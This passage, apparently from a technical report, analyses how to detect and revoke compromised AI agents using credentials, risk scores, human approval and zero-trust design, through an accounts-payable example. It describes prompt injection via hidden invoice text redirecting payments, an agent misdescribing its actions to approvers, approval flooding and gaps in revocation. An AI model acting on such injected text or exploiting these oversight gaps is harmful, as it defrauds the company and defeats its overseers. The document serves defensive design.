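A single-transaction credential covers one action, such as paying $4,200 to a named account, and stops working after one use. It serves more to limit what the agent can do after passing a test than to test the agent.

A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement from an issuer that other parties can check. In *AgentDID* (2026), a qualified issuer examines an agent's claims before signing them. One sample credential gives an agent a rating of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests for agents. A company choosing between unfamiliar agents may find such a rating useful, but it comes from a past test and stays the same if the agent is later hijacked.

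A second agent can also check the request, but its success depends heavily on what it sees. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that turns each tool call into a standard description and uses it to produce an approval card. Many existing systems instead show the approver the agent's own account of what it is about to do. Fifteen language models acting as approvers refused 30 percent of attacks when they saw only the agent's account and 98 percent when they saw the card. In one example, the agent had added an extra recipient to an email and left this out of its account. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the account and refused it when they saw the card.

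The cards also led the models to refuse 16 percent of harmless requests. Most of these refusals were over placeholder text that Kodathala and colleagues had used in place of real messages, and without those refusals the rate would have been 2 percent. In the email example, the user's task named the correct recipient, so the card alone revealed the mismatch. If a clerk's request gives no account number, the second agent would have to look it up in the supplier register, and that check would not help if the first agent could edit the register.

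Other evidence on automated reviewers is less favourable. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites the AmPermBench benchmark, in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

The last option is a person's approval. Kodathala and colleagues argue that approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action the system then carries out. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition if the agent, or anyone with access to the chat, can supply it. A general approval of "this task" fails the second because the agent can change the payment afterwards. In their design, the person reads the card on her phone, the phone signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the described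 action, and the gateway carries out only the version it stored.

The table compares the six options against a stolen token, altered software and prompt injection.

| Proof | Stolen token | Altered software | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tied to a key | Detects it unless the thief can also use the key | Misses it if the altered program can use the key | Misses it |
| Fresh attestation | Detects it if the token works only from the attested machine | Detects it if the attestation covers the altered part | Misses it |
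| Single-transaction credential | Detects reuse or a changed payment | Detects reuse or a changed payment | Detects a changed account only if the credential named the right one first |
| Third-party verifiable credential | Misses it unless the holder must also prove possession of a key | Misses it until the issuer finds out and revokes the credential | Misses it |
| Second agent's check | May detect an unusual request | May detect an unusual request | Detects it if the checker sees the real call and knows the right account |
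| Person's approval | Detects it if the person notices an unexpected request | Detects it if the harmful action is visible | Detects it if the person checks the account independently |

### When the fault reaches the proof

A proof can expose a fault only if the fault hasn't also compromised the source of the proof. A test of key possession stops a thief with a copied token, but not an agent that has followed the instructions in the white text, because the agent still holds its key.

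A healthy agent and an agent hijacked by prompt injection both pass the key test every time, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, a pass is no evidence against hijacking. Suppose a risk score of 2 percent consists of 1 percent for a stolen token and 1 percent for prompt injection, and a thief always fails the test. A pass rules out theft and lowers the risk to about 1 percent. But if the alarm came from a payment to an unknown account just after the agent read an invoice, the split might be 0.1 percent theft and 1.9 percent injection, and a pass would lower the risk only to 1.9 percent. A system that reset the score to its usual 0.1 percent after any successful step-up would then understate the risk by a factor of 19.

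A hijacked agent can't forge the hardware's signature on an attestation, but attestation doesn't detect the white text because the program hasn't changed. The proof must therefore come from a source the agent can't forge and also cover what went wrong. Budzyn and colleagues concede a similar limit in zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a message satisfies a policy without revealing its contents. A hallucinated or malicious message that satisfies the policy still produces a valid proof.

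A phone call to the stationery firm meets both conditions. The clerk uses a number already on file, which the invoice can't change, and she asks who owns the account. If she used the number printed on the invoice, the fraudster could answer. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 red-team study that Kodathala and colleagues describe, includes a similar mistake. Two agents correctly distrusted a fraudulent email, then tried to verify their owner by asking a chat account that the attacker might have controlled.

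### Limiting what a pass can buy

A credential can reduce the damage from a hijacked agent even when it doesn't help detect the hijacking. With its usual token, a hijacked accounts-payable agent could steal $297,000 in thirty payments, each under the per-payment limit. With a credential that covers only one payment of $4,200, it could steal at most $4,200.

Protection against prompt injection depends largely on who fills in the account number. If the identity server takes it from the supplier register before the agent reads the invoice, the gateway will refuse a payment to any other account, and the refusal becomes new evidence for the risk score. If the agent supplies the number after reading the white text, the credential will name the stranger's account. The agent could also steal the same $297,000 by requesting thirty credentials in a row, unless the issuer keeps a running total. So the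 reply holds for each credential, but the company still has to control how the agent gets the next one.

*Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) has the issuer require evidence before it issues a certificate for an action. A policy selects the requirements based on the proposed action and its risk. Each requirement specifies what the evidence must show, which sources count and how old the evidence may be. The system marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown. It denies the action if any requirement is violated, asks for more evidence if something is unknown, and refers the request to a person if an approval is missing. When every requirement is satisfied, it issues a certificate for that exact action. The certificate works once and expires no later than any of the evidence supporting it. The gateway rechecks live conditions just before it acts.

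In He and Yu's main example, an agent wants to make a standby database the new primary. It needs one record showing that the standby is up to date and another showing that the old primary can no longer accept changes. Repeating the first check doesn't supply the second record. For the $50,000 payment, a company might require a matching purchase order and a bank's confirmation, less than a day old, of who owns the account.

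A list of requirements can stop a high score from making up for missing evidence. He and Yu prove that if a rule adds up points without a ceiling, enough points from other sources can outweigh a missing requirement. Under such a rule, an agent with 5,000 correct payments might skip the bank's confirmation of who owns a new account. Their system prevents this because it doesn't count past payments as evidence of who owns the account.

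He and Yu tested a prototype in 2,730 simulated trials, using seven controllers on 13 database scenarios with 30 variations of each. The trials did not involve a language model. The table shows the results for three of the controllers, each tested in 390 trials.

| Controller | Completed without harm | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Checks permissions only | 180 | 180 |
| Also checks current conditions just before acting | 120 | 30 |
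| Cognitive Admission Control | 120 | 0 |

Most of the scenarios called for refusal, so 120 completions is not low. The permissions-only count also includes some actions that went ahead after the agent had lost its authority. Rechecking current conditions, without any certificate, prevented 150 of the 180 harmful outcomes. The remaining 30 came from one scenario in which three approvals shared a hidden source of error. The system built by He and Yu handled that scenario because they had specified which sources were connected, which a company won't always know. They designed the scenarios around their own mechanisms and accept that the tests don't establish a general advantage over a competent check of live conditions.

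### Credentials that depend on a score

Some designs use a trust score to decide whether a credential works. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes an agent's reputation, its public record, from trust, a private threshold set by whoever assigns it a task. An agent with a good reputation can still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes task.

Budzyn and colleagues add automatic revocation. A dedicated service scores each agent on telemetry, response time, cost, language-model token use, and how often its cryptographic proofs succeed. The agent that assigns work chooses a trust threshold to match the risk of each task. If an agent's score falls below a global minimum, a *smart contract*, a program that runs automatically on a blockchain, revokes its verifiable credentials. Once the revocation spreads, the agent can no longer establish authorized connections with other agents.

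Budzyn and colleagues describe their work as primarily theoretical and report no tests of the trust model. The model's inputs also mix efficiency with security. If a slow payment service delays the accounts-payable agent, its trust score falls even though nobody has attacked it. A hijacked agent that works quickly and cheaply can keep a high score.

*Skillsets on the Chain* (2026) uses a moving average:

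$$T_t=\rho\,T_{t-1}+(1-\rho)\,s_t$$

Here $T$ is the agent's trust score, $s_t$ is the result of the latest assessment of one of its skills, and $\rho$ determines how much past results count. If $T$ falls below a threshold, a smart contract can blacklist the agent's public key or confiscate computing credits that the agent put up as a deposit. With $\rho$ at 0.9, an agent that starts with a trust score of 0.9 and then scores zero every time falls below 0.5 after six assessments.

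*AgentCap* (2026) reacts faster. An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. Each normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1, and each anomaly removes 30 percent of the score. Three anomalies in a row lower a starting score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to write after the second anomaly, and the system isolates it in a sandbox after the third.

A test of 23 configurations varied the starting score, the two rates and the thresholds. The system isolated the agent after between 1 and 10 anomalies, and the legitimate request in each trial remained authorized. This shows how the settings affect the speed of the response. It provides little evidence about false alarms, which depend on how often the system labels honest work as anomalous. If it does so for a share $q$ of a healthy agent's outcomes, and nothing else intervenes, the agent's average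 trust settles at

$$t^{*}=\frac{r(1-q)}{r(1-q)+dq}$$

where $r$ is the recovery rate of 0.01 and $d$ is the penalty of 0.3. With 1 percent of outcomes mislabelled, trust settles at about 0.77. With 5 percent, it settles at 0.39, as low as after two anomalies in a row, and the agent would lose its write permission. The opposite problem is that a single large theft counts as only one anomaly, so the default settings would revoke nothing until the agent did something else wrong.

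Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, propose adding evidence about an agent's behaviour to its identity and adapting its running environment to how much the agent is trusted. They aim to stop malicious instructions that lie dormant in an agent's memory until something triggers them, and claim to prove an upper limit on the chance that such an attack succeeds. The proof applies to their formal model, so it holds for real attacks only to the extent that the model describes them accurately.

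### The limits of asking a person

Human approval can catch faults that key tests and attestation miss, but people have limited time and attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the system approved actions automatically, sometimes because users had turned off prompts that would have appeared hundreds of times per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. The paper's data covers only reported problems, so it doesn't show how often approval fails overall.

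*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it evaluated relied heavily on user approval. Often the only alternative was a language model reviewer that users had little or no control over.

Suppose the clerk must approve all 60 invoices that the accounts-payable agent handles each day, and one request in a thousand is bad. She will see a bad one about every 17 working days. If the system asks her only about requests with a risk above 2 percent, and its scores are accurate, she will get fewer prompts and at least one in fifty will be bad, which gives her more reason to read them.

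This selective approach is one of the main reasons to use a risk score. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described it as the only approach claimed to combine high security with low fatigue, and the only one with no production use, so there is little evidence that it reduces fatigue in practice.

Reviewers can also become less careful over time. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported this, and described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. This can distort the next score, which uses the clerk's answers as evidence. The system might count fifty quick approvals as fifty confirmations that the agent is safe, when they may show only that the clerk is tired.

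An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by sending many requests. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a person who overlooks some differences between the card and the task. Flooding this approver succeeded every time when the number of requests was unlimited, and still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of trials when it was limited. They chose the simulated person's error rates, so these figures are not estimates of how real people would perform. In tests of existing agent software, none of the seven products whose limits they could measure capped pending requests, and four of the eight approval mechanisms in another test allowed the action to change after approval.

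The person must also judge the right information. In a separate simulation, the agent lied about what it was doing. An approver who compared the display with the user's task let through 54 percent of attacks when shown the agent's account and 3 percent when shown the gateway's card. But an approver who believed the agent's explanation let through 54 percent even with the card, because the card included that explanation. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the rate to 5 percent.

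Delay is harder to eliminate. If the agent asks for approval at 2 a.m. and the clerk arrives at 8:30, its one-hour token will have expired long before she answers. The system has to store the request, obtain a new token and check that the evidence is still current. Limits meant to prevent a flood of requests can also block legitimate work. The default settings in Kodathala and colleagues' gateway allow three pending requests per person, so an agent with twenty unusual invoices to pay overnight couldn't queue the fourth. If the company raises the limit to twenty, the clerk will find twenty payments waiting in the morning, some already late.

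## Getting a changed decision to every place the credential works

After an agent's risk score rises, the agent can keep using a service that accepts its old token until the new decision reaches that service or the token expires. Many services check only the token's signature, scope and expiry time, none of which change when the score does.

The period of exposure has three parts. The detection delay runs from the compromise to the rise in the score. The delivery delay is the time the new decision takes to reach the system that acts on it. The third part is the remaining life of any token the agent already holds. An agent that makes $r$ calls a second can therefore make

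$$N=r\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{deliver}}+t_{\text{token}})$$

calls before it has to stop.

Suppose a hijacked agent makes 2 calls a second. Detection takes 5 minutes, the decision reaches the identity server a minute later, and tokens last an hour. If the agent renewed its token just before the decision arrived, it can keep making calls for another 60 minutes, for a total of 66 minutes and 7,920 calls. If the gateway checks every call against the agent's current status, the agent is stopped after 6 minutes and 720 calls, even if its token hasn't expired.

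If each of those 720 calls were a payment of $9,900, they would add up to about $7.1 million, so fast revocation doesn't replace a daily limit.

Detection can also account for most of the delay. If it takes 48 hours, as Microsoft's offline detections can, the agent makes 345,600 calls before the score changes. Checking every call would then reduce the total number of calls by only 2 percent.

### Shorter tokens, status checks and pushed events

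A company can shorten the token's lifetime, have the gateway check the agent's status, or have the identity server send out changes as they happen. The table compares these methods for 1,000 agents, each making 2 calls a second to one service, with the same detection and delivery delays.

| Method | Longest exposure | Calls per agent | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens | 66 minutes | 7,920 | 1,000 token requests an hour |
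| Five-minute tokens | 11 minutes | 1,320 | 12,000 token requests an hour |
| Status check on every call | 6 minutes | 720 | 7.2 million checks an hour |
| Status check, with answers reused for 30 seconds | 6.5 minutes | 780 | 120,000 checks an hour |
| Pushed events | 6 minutes | 720 | One message per change |

Short-lived tokens work with services that can't check anything except the token. But they help only if the identity server has the new score and refuses the next token request. They also lead to more token requests when an agent uses several services. In Microsoft's system, for example, each token is valid for one resource, so an agent that uses three services needs three sets of tokens.

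Status checks can cover more than revocation. Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are triggering a rethink of enterprise identity*, an opinion piece from April 2026, suggests checking whether the identity is still active, whether the system has flagged it as high risk, and whether its location has changed unexpectedly. These checks matter most when an agent works for hours, because its account may be locked or its permissions reduced mid-task. Reusing each answer for 30 seconds removes over 98 percent of the status-check traffic, but allows up to 60 more calls after the status changes.

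Pushing events creates the least traffic when changes are rare, but every service must be able to receive them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*, services that relied on another organization's sign-in had no way to receive security updates after login, though sessions often last days or weeks.

If a company both pushes events and uses five-minute tokens, a lost message can let through 1,320 calls instead of 7,920.

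### How one system notifies another

*OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines a common way to send these events from a *transmitter* to a *receiver*. In the accounts-payable case, the identity server would usually be the transmitter and the payment service the receiver. The payment service can also transmit events, which give the identity server more telemetry.

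Each message is a *security event token*, a notice that identifies the issuer, the subject and the event. Despite the name, it doesn't grant access. The transmitter can push it to the receiver's web address, or the receiver can poll the transmitter for new messages. Polling once a minute can delay delivery by up to a minute.

The subject of a message can be as narrow as one token, or it can combine details such as a user, an application and a session. If an agent works for a clerk and the company has registered the agent as an application, the company can revoke only the sessions that match both the clerk and the agent. A message that names only the clerk could end all her sessions.

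The transmitter can also put the same transaction number on messages that have one cause, such as one reporting a revoked session and another reporting a deleted key. A scoring system can use this number to avoid counting one incident as two independent pieces of evidence.

The receiver has to verify that the message comes from the expected issuer and make its best effort to process every part of the subject. The framework doesn't require the receiver to restrict access. Each deployment decides whether an event is informational or requires enforcement, so a payment service can follow the standard and only log a warning. The company has to agree on the response with each service in advance.

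A company that extends the format by adding an "agent" field to the subject must also decide whether to mark the field as critical. If it does, any service that can't process the field must discard the whole message, and the agent keeps its access. If it doesn't, such a service might act on the clerk's name alone and log her out too.

### Eight events, none specific to AI agents

The framework carries messages, and other standards define what those messages mean. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) defines eight events (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025).

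| Event | What it reports | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | A session is no longer valid | The company ends the agent's overnight session |
| Token claims change | Information in a token has a new value | The payment limit falls from $10,000 to $500 |
| Credential change | Someone has created, changed, revoked or deleted a credential | An administrator revokes the agent's certificate |
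| Assurance level change | The strength of the sign-in method has changed | The clerk signs in again with a security key |
| Device compliance change | A device has started or stopped meeting policy | The clerk's laptop no longer meets policy |
| Session established | The transmitter has started a session | The payment service reports a new session |
| Session presented | The transmitter has seen a session in use | The supplier register reports activity at 3 a.m. |
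| Risk level change | The subject's risk level has changed | The agent's level rises from low to high |

A risk level change must give the new level as low, medium or high. These levels are too coarse for the cost rule, which still lets an agent with a 6 percent risk use the public business directory but blocks one with a 50 percent risk, since both could be reported as "high". The transmitter can add the exact figure in an extra field, but a receiver that doesn't understand the field must ignore it.

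The Shared Signals Framework covers "human or robotic principals", and CAEP covers "human or robotic users", so an AI agent can be the subject of an event. But CAEP has no event for a prompt injection, a changed goal or a new delegation. A transmitter could report an injection as the reason for a higher risk level, as long as the receiver can interpret that reason.

Both specifications became final on 2 September 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page. Developers first tested products against the final versions that October, according to the foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025).

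A separate profile, which sets the minimum features products need to work together, is still a draft. The February version, the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), describes uses of the session-revoked and credential-change events but doesn't require products to support every use. A company that relies on risk levels should therefore ask each supplier whether its product supports the event that reports changes in them. In September 2026 the working group agreed to revise the draft and restart its review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

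Other drafts address agents more directly. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents instead of proposing new protocols. In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced working-group drafts on authorizing agents' tool calls and on handling requests that need something more, such as approval, before policy can allow them.

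An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, would put an agent's trust level in its identity token. Services could then read the level without another query, but the level would be out of date if the agent's behaviour changed after the identity server issued the token.

### Credentials that stay out of reach

If the payment service accepts a fixed API key, the agent never asks the identity server for a token, so blocking the agent there doesn't stop its payments. The key keeps working until someone disables it at the payment service. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the key in a gateway and giving the agent only a short-lived token for the gateway.

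When an agent acts for a signed-in clerk in Microsoft's system, the identity server issues the token to the clerk, so an access policy assigned to the agent's own identity doesn't cover it. Administrators must assign the policy to users instead. An agent that also acts under its own identity needs both policies.

A service may also never receive events about a new agent. Some transmitters include no subjects by default, so the receiver must add each one. If the company creates a temporary agent for every batch of invoices and doesn't add each one to the stream, the payment service won't receive an event when one of those agents is compromised.

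*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala et al., 2025) gives the example of a compromised agent with sessions at three separate services. Revoking its token at the identity server may not end all three sessions, especially if the services have stored its permissions, and the attacker needs only one service that still accepts the agent.

One proposed solution is a shared record of each agent's sessions that every gateway checks. When an agent is compromised, a central authority marks all of that agent's sessions as terminated, whichever protocols they use. Gateways then block new requests and close any open connections.

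The same record can spread a lower trust score. In one scenario, a payment agent starts looking for unrelated user-profiling services and sets off a few minor alerts. The authority marks its session "ReducedTrust". When the agent next requests a large payment, the gateway reads the label and either requires proof of recent approval from whoever controls the agent or lowers the payment limit. Because each gateway applies its own policy, the business directory could ignore the same label.

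Huang and colleagues propose this design and illustrate it with scenarios that include no measurements of speed or reliability. They list a single point of failure among the drawbacks of running the framework centrally. Anyone who gained control of the record could lock out every agent or remove every warning.

### When one agent in a chain is compromised

Suppose the company divides the accounts-payable work among three agents. A clerk gives a batch of invoices to an intake agent, which passes the details to a matching agent. The matching agent then asks a payment agent to pay. The payment agent is allowed to read the supplier register and request payments. Now suppose the intake agent follows instructions hidden in white text on an invoice.

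Revoking only the intake agent's token leaves the other two agents free to act on its bad instructions, but revoking all three tokens also stops the payment agent's unrelated work for other departments.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, avoid this choice by separating the permissions an agent has received from those it can use now. For a given chain of delegation, the permissions in force are

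$$E=D\cap B\cap K$$

where $D$ is the set of actions delegated through the chain, $B$ is the set currently allowed on this branch of the work, and $K$ is the set that policy allows given the condition of the agent and any relevant agents above it. An action must be in all three sets. A change in an agent's condition can therefore remove actions or restore them, but can never add one that nobody delegated.

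Suppose the policy treats the intake agent's condition as relevant to payments but not to reading the register. Khan and Syed's rules then produce these decisions for the payment agent:

| Situation | Read the register | Request a payment |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents are healthy | Allow | Allow |
| The intake agent's condition has deteriorated | Allow | Deny |
| The intake agent's status is missing or out of date | Allow | Deny |
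| The payment agent reads a malicious document, and policy isolates the branch | Allow only if the isolation policy permits it | Deny |
| An agent outside the chain is compromised | Allow | Allow |

None of these decisions changes a credential. The payment agent keeps its token and can resume payments without a new one if the intake agent recovers. But the decisions take effect only at services that check every request with the decision point. At a service that accepts the token without that check, the company would have to revoke the token.

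The rules also apply in reverse. If the payment agent reads a malicious document, the system reassesses the matching agent's work on the same batch. The matching agent can continue with other batches because the system doesn't treat it as compromised everywhere.

The event records when a monitor observed the problem, which may be several minutes after the problem began. If detection took 5 minutes, a policy that restricted only work delegated after the alert would let through whatever the intake agent had delegated during those minutes. But if the company treats the intake agent as relevant to every action, one false alarm could halt the whole department.

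Khan and Syed ran no experiments. Their guarantees follow from how they define the permission sets. They assume that status reports are accurate, delegation records are authentic and nothing can bypass the gateway. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy engine could use the same information about upstream agents, and that only a direct comparison would show whether their design does better.

### When the evidence no longer applies

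Agent-ZTA reacts to a report of a problem with an agent, but an agent can also become unsafe to trust when nobody has reported one. Suppose the company tests its accounts-payable agent on old invoices, signs the test report and later replaces the underlying model. The signature is still valid, but the report describes the agent with the old model.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds authorization around this distinction. A piece of evidence $e$ counts at time $t$ only if

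$$\text{Valid}(e,t)\land\text{Applicable}(e,X_t)$$

where $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. When that state changes, the system finds the evidence that may depend on it, rechecks the safety claims the evidence supports, and works out whether the agent's permissions should change. If a claim still has enough support, the permissions stay as they are.

A change in conditions can call for different permissions even when the agent stays the same. In Shajari's example, a company has approved a trading agent for certain market conditions. When a severe disruption means that approval no longer applies, the system lowers the agent's position limits, requires human approval or restricts it to making recommendations. New evidence can restore or expand its permissions, up to a ceiling set by whoever authorized the agent.

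The design also handles approvals that become outdated while waiting in a queue. Each time the agent's permissions change, the system increases a version number called the *authority epoch*. Suppose the accounts-payable agent gets approval under epoch 41 for a $9,500 payment to be processed at midnight. At 6 p.m. the company lowers the agent's limit to $500, which starts epoch 42. At midnight the payment service rejects the approval because it belongs to epoch 41. The agent would need new approval under the lower limit.

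The payment service will accept the old approval until it has the current epoch, so the check doesn't remove the delivery delay. The check can also reject harmless payments. If the company gives the agent access to another directory, the agent's permissions change, and its queued payments need new approval even though the payment limit is the same.

Shajari tested the design in one simulated trading system. The tests included checks that the agent lost and regained permissions as the evidence changed, and that a gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. The results show that the software followed its rules, but not that a company would identify everything its evidence depends on. Shajari doesn't claim that they carry over to other fields.

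### If the current status is unavailable

If the scoring service goes down, a gateway that relies on pushed events may not notice, because a broken connection looks the same as a period without changes. The Shared Signals Framework has an optional way to request a test message, which can reveal the failure. With short-lived tokens, the agent stops when its token expires if the identity server is also down. With a status check on every call, the gateway has to refuse the call or proceed without an answer.

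Khan and Syed default to refusing an action only when the missing status is relevant to it. They accept that this makes the system less available. If the service is down for 0.1 percent of a 30-day month, or 43 minutes, an agent making 2 calls a second could have about 5,200 calls refused.

If the outage is unrelated to an attack, the agent's risk is still the usual 0.1 percent, so under the cost rule the decisions on the $50,000 payment and the directory lookup stay the same.

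But an attacker may have caused the outage. Suppose the service is unavailable 6 percent of the time when an agent is compromised and 0.1 percent of the time when it is healthy. The outage then has a likelihood ratio of 60 and raises the risk to 5.7 percent. The company should therefore refuse the payment, which has a risk limit of 4.7 percent, but still allow the lookup, which has a limit of 9.1 percent.

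Many payments can wait. Holding the invoice queue for 43 minutes overnight does little harm if nothing is due before morning. Stopping an agent that blocks stolen bank cards does much more harm, because thieves can keep spending in the meantime. The gateway could let that agent continue for ten minutes on its last known status, but a compromised agent could then make up to 1,200 more calls.

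## How the loop fits into zero-trust architecture

The gateway, the decision point and the telemetry in the accounts-payable example are standard parts of *zero trust*, a security design that evaluates each request explicitly instead of trusting it because of its network location or past approval. Older networks checked people and software at the edge and then let them move freely inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's reference text on the subject, compares this to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint can mill about near the boarding gates. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. The architecture described in the publication already has a place for a score like the one in the loop.

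### What zero trust requires

Under Rose and colleagues' principles, a system grants access to each resource separately, for one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs. Permission to read the supplier register therefore doesn't let the accounts-payable agent request payments.

After a single check, an agent can make thousands of calls in an hour-long session. But Rose and colleagues also define zero trust in terms of decisions about each request, and they want the system to keep re-evaluating trust during a session, for example when it detects unusual activity. The risk-scoring loop depends on this stricter reading of zero trust.

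They also require access policy to be dynamic and to reflect the current state of the requester and its machine. The policy may also include behavioural evidence, such as measured deviations from usual patterns, so zero trust permits behavioural scoring but doesn't require it.

Without a risk score, a company can still tie the agent's token to a key, check the software on its machine and limit it to the resources it needs. A thief who copies the token to another computer then can't use it, and a hijacked accounts-payable agent can't reach the payroll system. But Rose and colleagues accept that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach, which for this agent means the supplier register and payments of up to $10,000.

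The loop adds a way to respond when an agent misuses the permissions it has been given. If an agent that normally reads 60 supplier records a day reads 40,000, its token, machine and scope would all pass their checks, and only its behaviour gives a reason to stop it. A fixed daily cap could also stop it, so a score is most useful where nobody has thought to set a cap, or where a cap low enough to prevent data theft would block legitimate work.

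Behaviour also matters more for agents than for people because there is less other evidence to judge them by. In its zero-trust guidance for AI, Microsoft says that agents usually lack the sign-in signals people provide, such as multi-factor authentication, a managed device and a location. In the same guidance, Microsoft warns against scoring risk without enforcing policies based on the score. Its identity service allows agents' token requests by default, so without a policy that uses the risk level, the service can record an agent as high risk and keep issuing it tokens.

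### The trust algorithm

In Rose and colleagues' design, the decision point contains a *policy engine*, which decides whether to grant access by running a *trust algorithm*. The algorithm has five inputs:

- the request, including the resource and the software making the request
- a database of people and programs, with their privileges and sometimes their past behaviour
- a database of machines, which the engine compares with the observed state of the machine in use
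- the requirements of the resource, such as a strong sign-in
- threat intelligence, such as known attack signatures

A company can set the weight of each input itself or rely on a vendor's proprietary weights. Rose and colleagues give no formula for combining the inputs, but Bayesian updating is one way to do so.

Trust algorithms differ in two ways. A *criteria-based* algorithm grants access only if the request meets every condition, while a *score-based* algorithm combines weighted evidence into a confidence level and compares it with the resource's threshold. Unlike a higher risk score, a higher confidence level favors access. Separately, a *singular* algorithm considers each request alone, while a *contextual* one takes recent history into account. The accounts-payable agent could face any of the four combinations.

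| | Criteria-based | Score-based |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Allow the payment if the account is in the register and the amount is under $10,000 | Add points for a known machine, a usual hour and a registered account |
| Contextual | Allow the payment if today's total stays under $20,000 | Compare the agent's recent behaviour with its baseline and update its score |

The loop's scoring step is contextual and score-based. RATION, which counts an agent's actions during a task and compares them with limits, is contextual but criteria-based. A ban on turning off logging is singular and criteria-based.

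As in He and Yu's case of missing evidence, a high total can hide a low score on one factor. Suppose the company gives identity a weight of 0.4, the machine 0.3 and behaviour 0.3, with a threshold of 0.75. The agent follows the white text on the invoice and requests a payment to a stranger. Its identity and machine each score 1 and its behaviour scores 0.2, so the total is 0.76 and the payment goes through. A separate condition that the account must be in the register would stop the payment.

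Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms, which consider a user's recent history when evaluating a request, where a company's systems can support them. In their example, a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly opens more than 100, and the system sends an alert. They also claim that a contextual algorithm can mitigate attacks that stay close to normal requests. That is harder to accept, because the more closely an attack resembles past requests, the harder it is to detect by comparing it with them. For example, an agent's payment to a stranger can use the same tool calls as any other payment.

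### Where each step happens

Besides the policy engine, the decision point contains a *policy administrator*, software that carries out the engine's decisions by opening and closing connections and issuing credentials for each session. The loop maps onto zero trust as follows.

| Step in the loop | Zero-trust component | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Enforcement points, activity logs and machine monitoring | The gateway records a request to pay an unknown account |
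| Score | Trust algorithm | The risk rises from 0.1 to 2 percent |
| Decide | Policy engine | The engine compares the costs of allowing, checking and refusing |
| Demand stronger proof | Policy administrator and enforcement point | The administrator pauses the session while a clerk phones the supplier |
| Restrict or revoke | Policy administrator and enforcement point | The administrator closes the connection and issues no new token |
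| Observe again | Enforcement points and logs, feeding the trust algorithm | The clerk's answer becomes new evidence |

### Does earned trust contradict zero trust?

Trust scores seem to conflict with zero trust, which was meant to end standing trust based on past approval. For example, an agent that has paid 5,000 invoices correctly starts the next one with a better score than a new agent.

One reply is that zero trust forbids only *implicit* trust, which is trust that nobody has checked. The engine recalculates the score from recorded evidence and treats it as only one of several inputs. Rose and colleagues list previously observed behaviour among the things a policy may consider. If the agent starts to fail, its score falls, which reduces its access.

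This answers the objection in principle, but in practice a high score can work like a permanent permission. Suppose the company stops phoning suppliers about $50,000 payments when the agent's trust score is above 0.95, and its score is 0.97. A thief who copies the agent's token also gets the benefit of its score, so his first $50,000 payment goes through without a call. The score falls only when somebody reports a failure. If the first complaint takes three weeks, the agent will have handled about 900 more invoices with its privileges intact.

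The company's ability to revoke the score doesn't help much. It can revoke ordinary permissions too, but they become standing privileges because nobody revokes them. In an example from Microsoft's guidance, when a company disables an agent, the agent's permissions stay in the directory, and anyone who re-enables the agent restores them all without a new approval.

### A score that can only restrict

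A simple design rule removes most of the conflict. The company fixes the most an agent may do, and the score can reduce that but never extend it. If $M$ is the fixed maximum and $A(s)$ is the set of actions that policy allows at score $s$, the agent may do only what is in both:

$$\text{permitted}=M\cap A(s)$$

Suppose $M$ allows payments of up to $10,000. A poor score could cut the limit to $500, and a recovery could restore it to $10,000. Raising it to $50,000 would require a person to approve a new maximum, even if the agent had a perfect record.

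Khan and Syed's Agent-ZTA model applies the same kind of bound to delegated work. They treat a further condition as optional: new evidence against an agent must never add to its permissions. This condition is worth requiring because, without it, a badly written policy could let a suspicious agent do something within its maximum that a healthy one can't.

The maximum on an agent's permissions must also cover the checks required before it acts. If a good score lets the agent make a $50,000 payment without the usual phone call, the agent gains power even though its list of permitted actions hasn't changed. So "pay $50,000 after a phone call" and "pay $50,000" have to count as different permissions.

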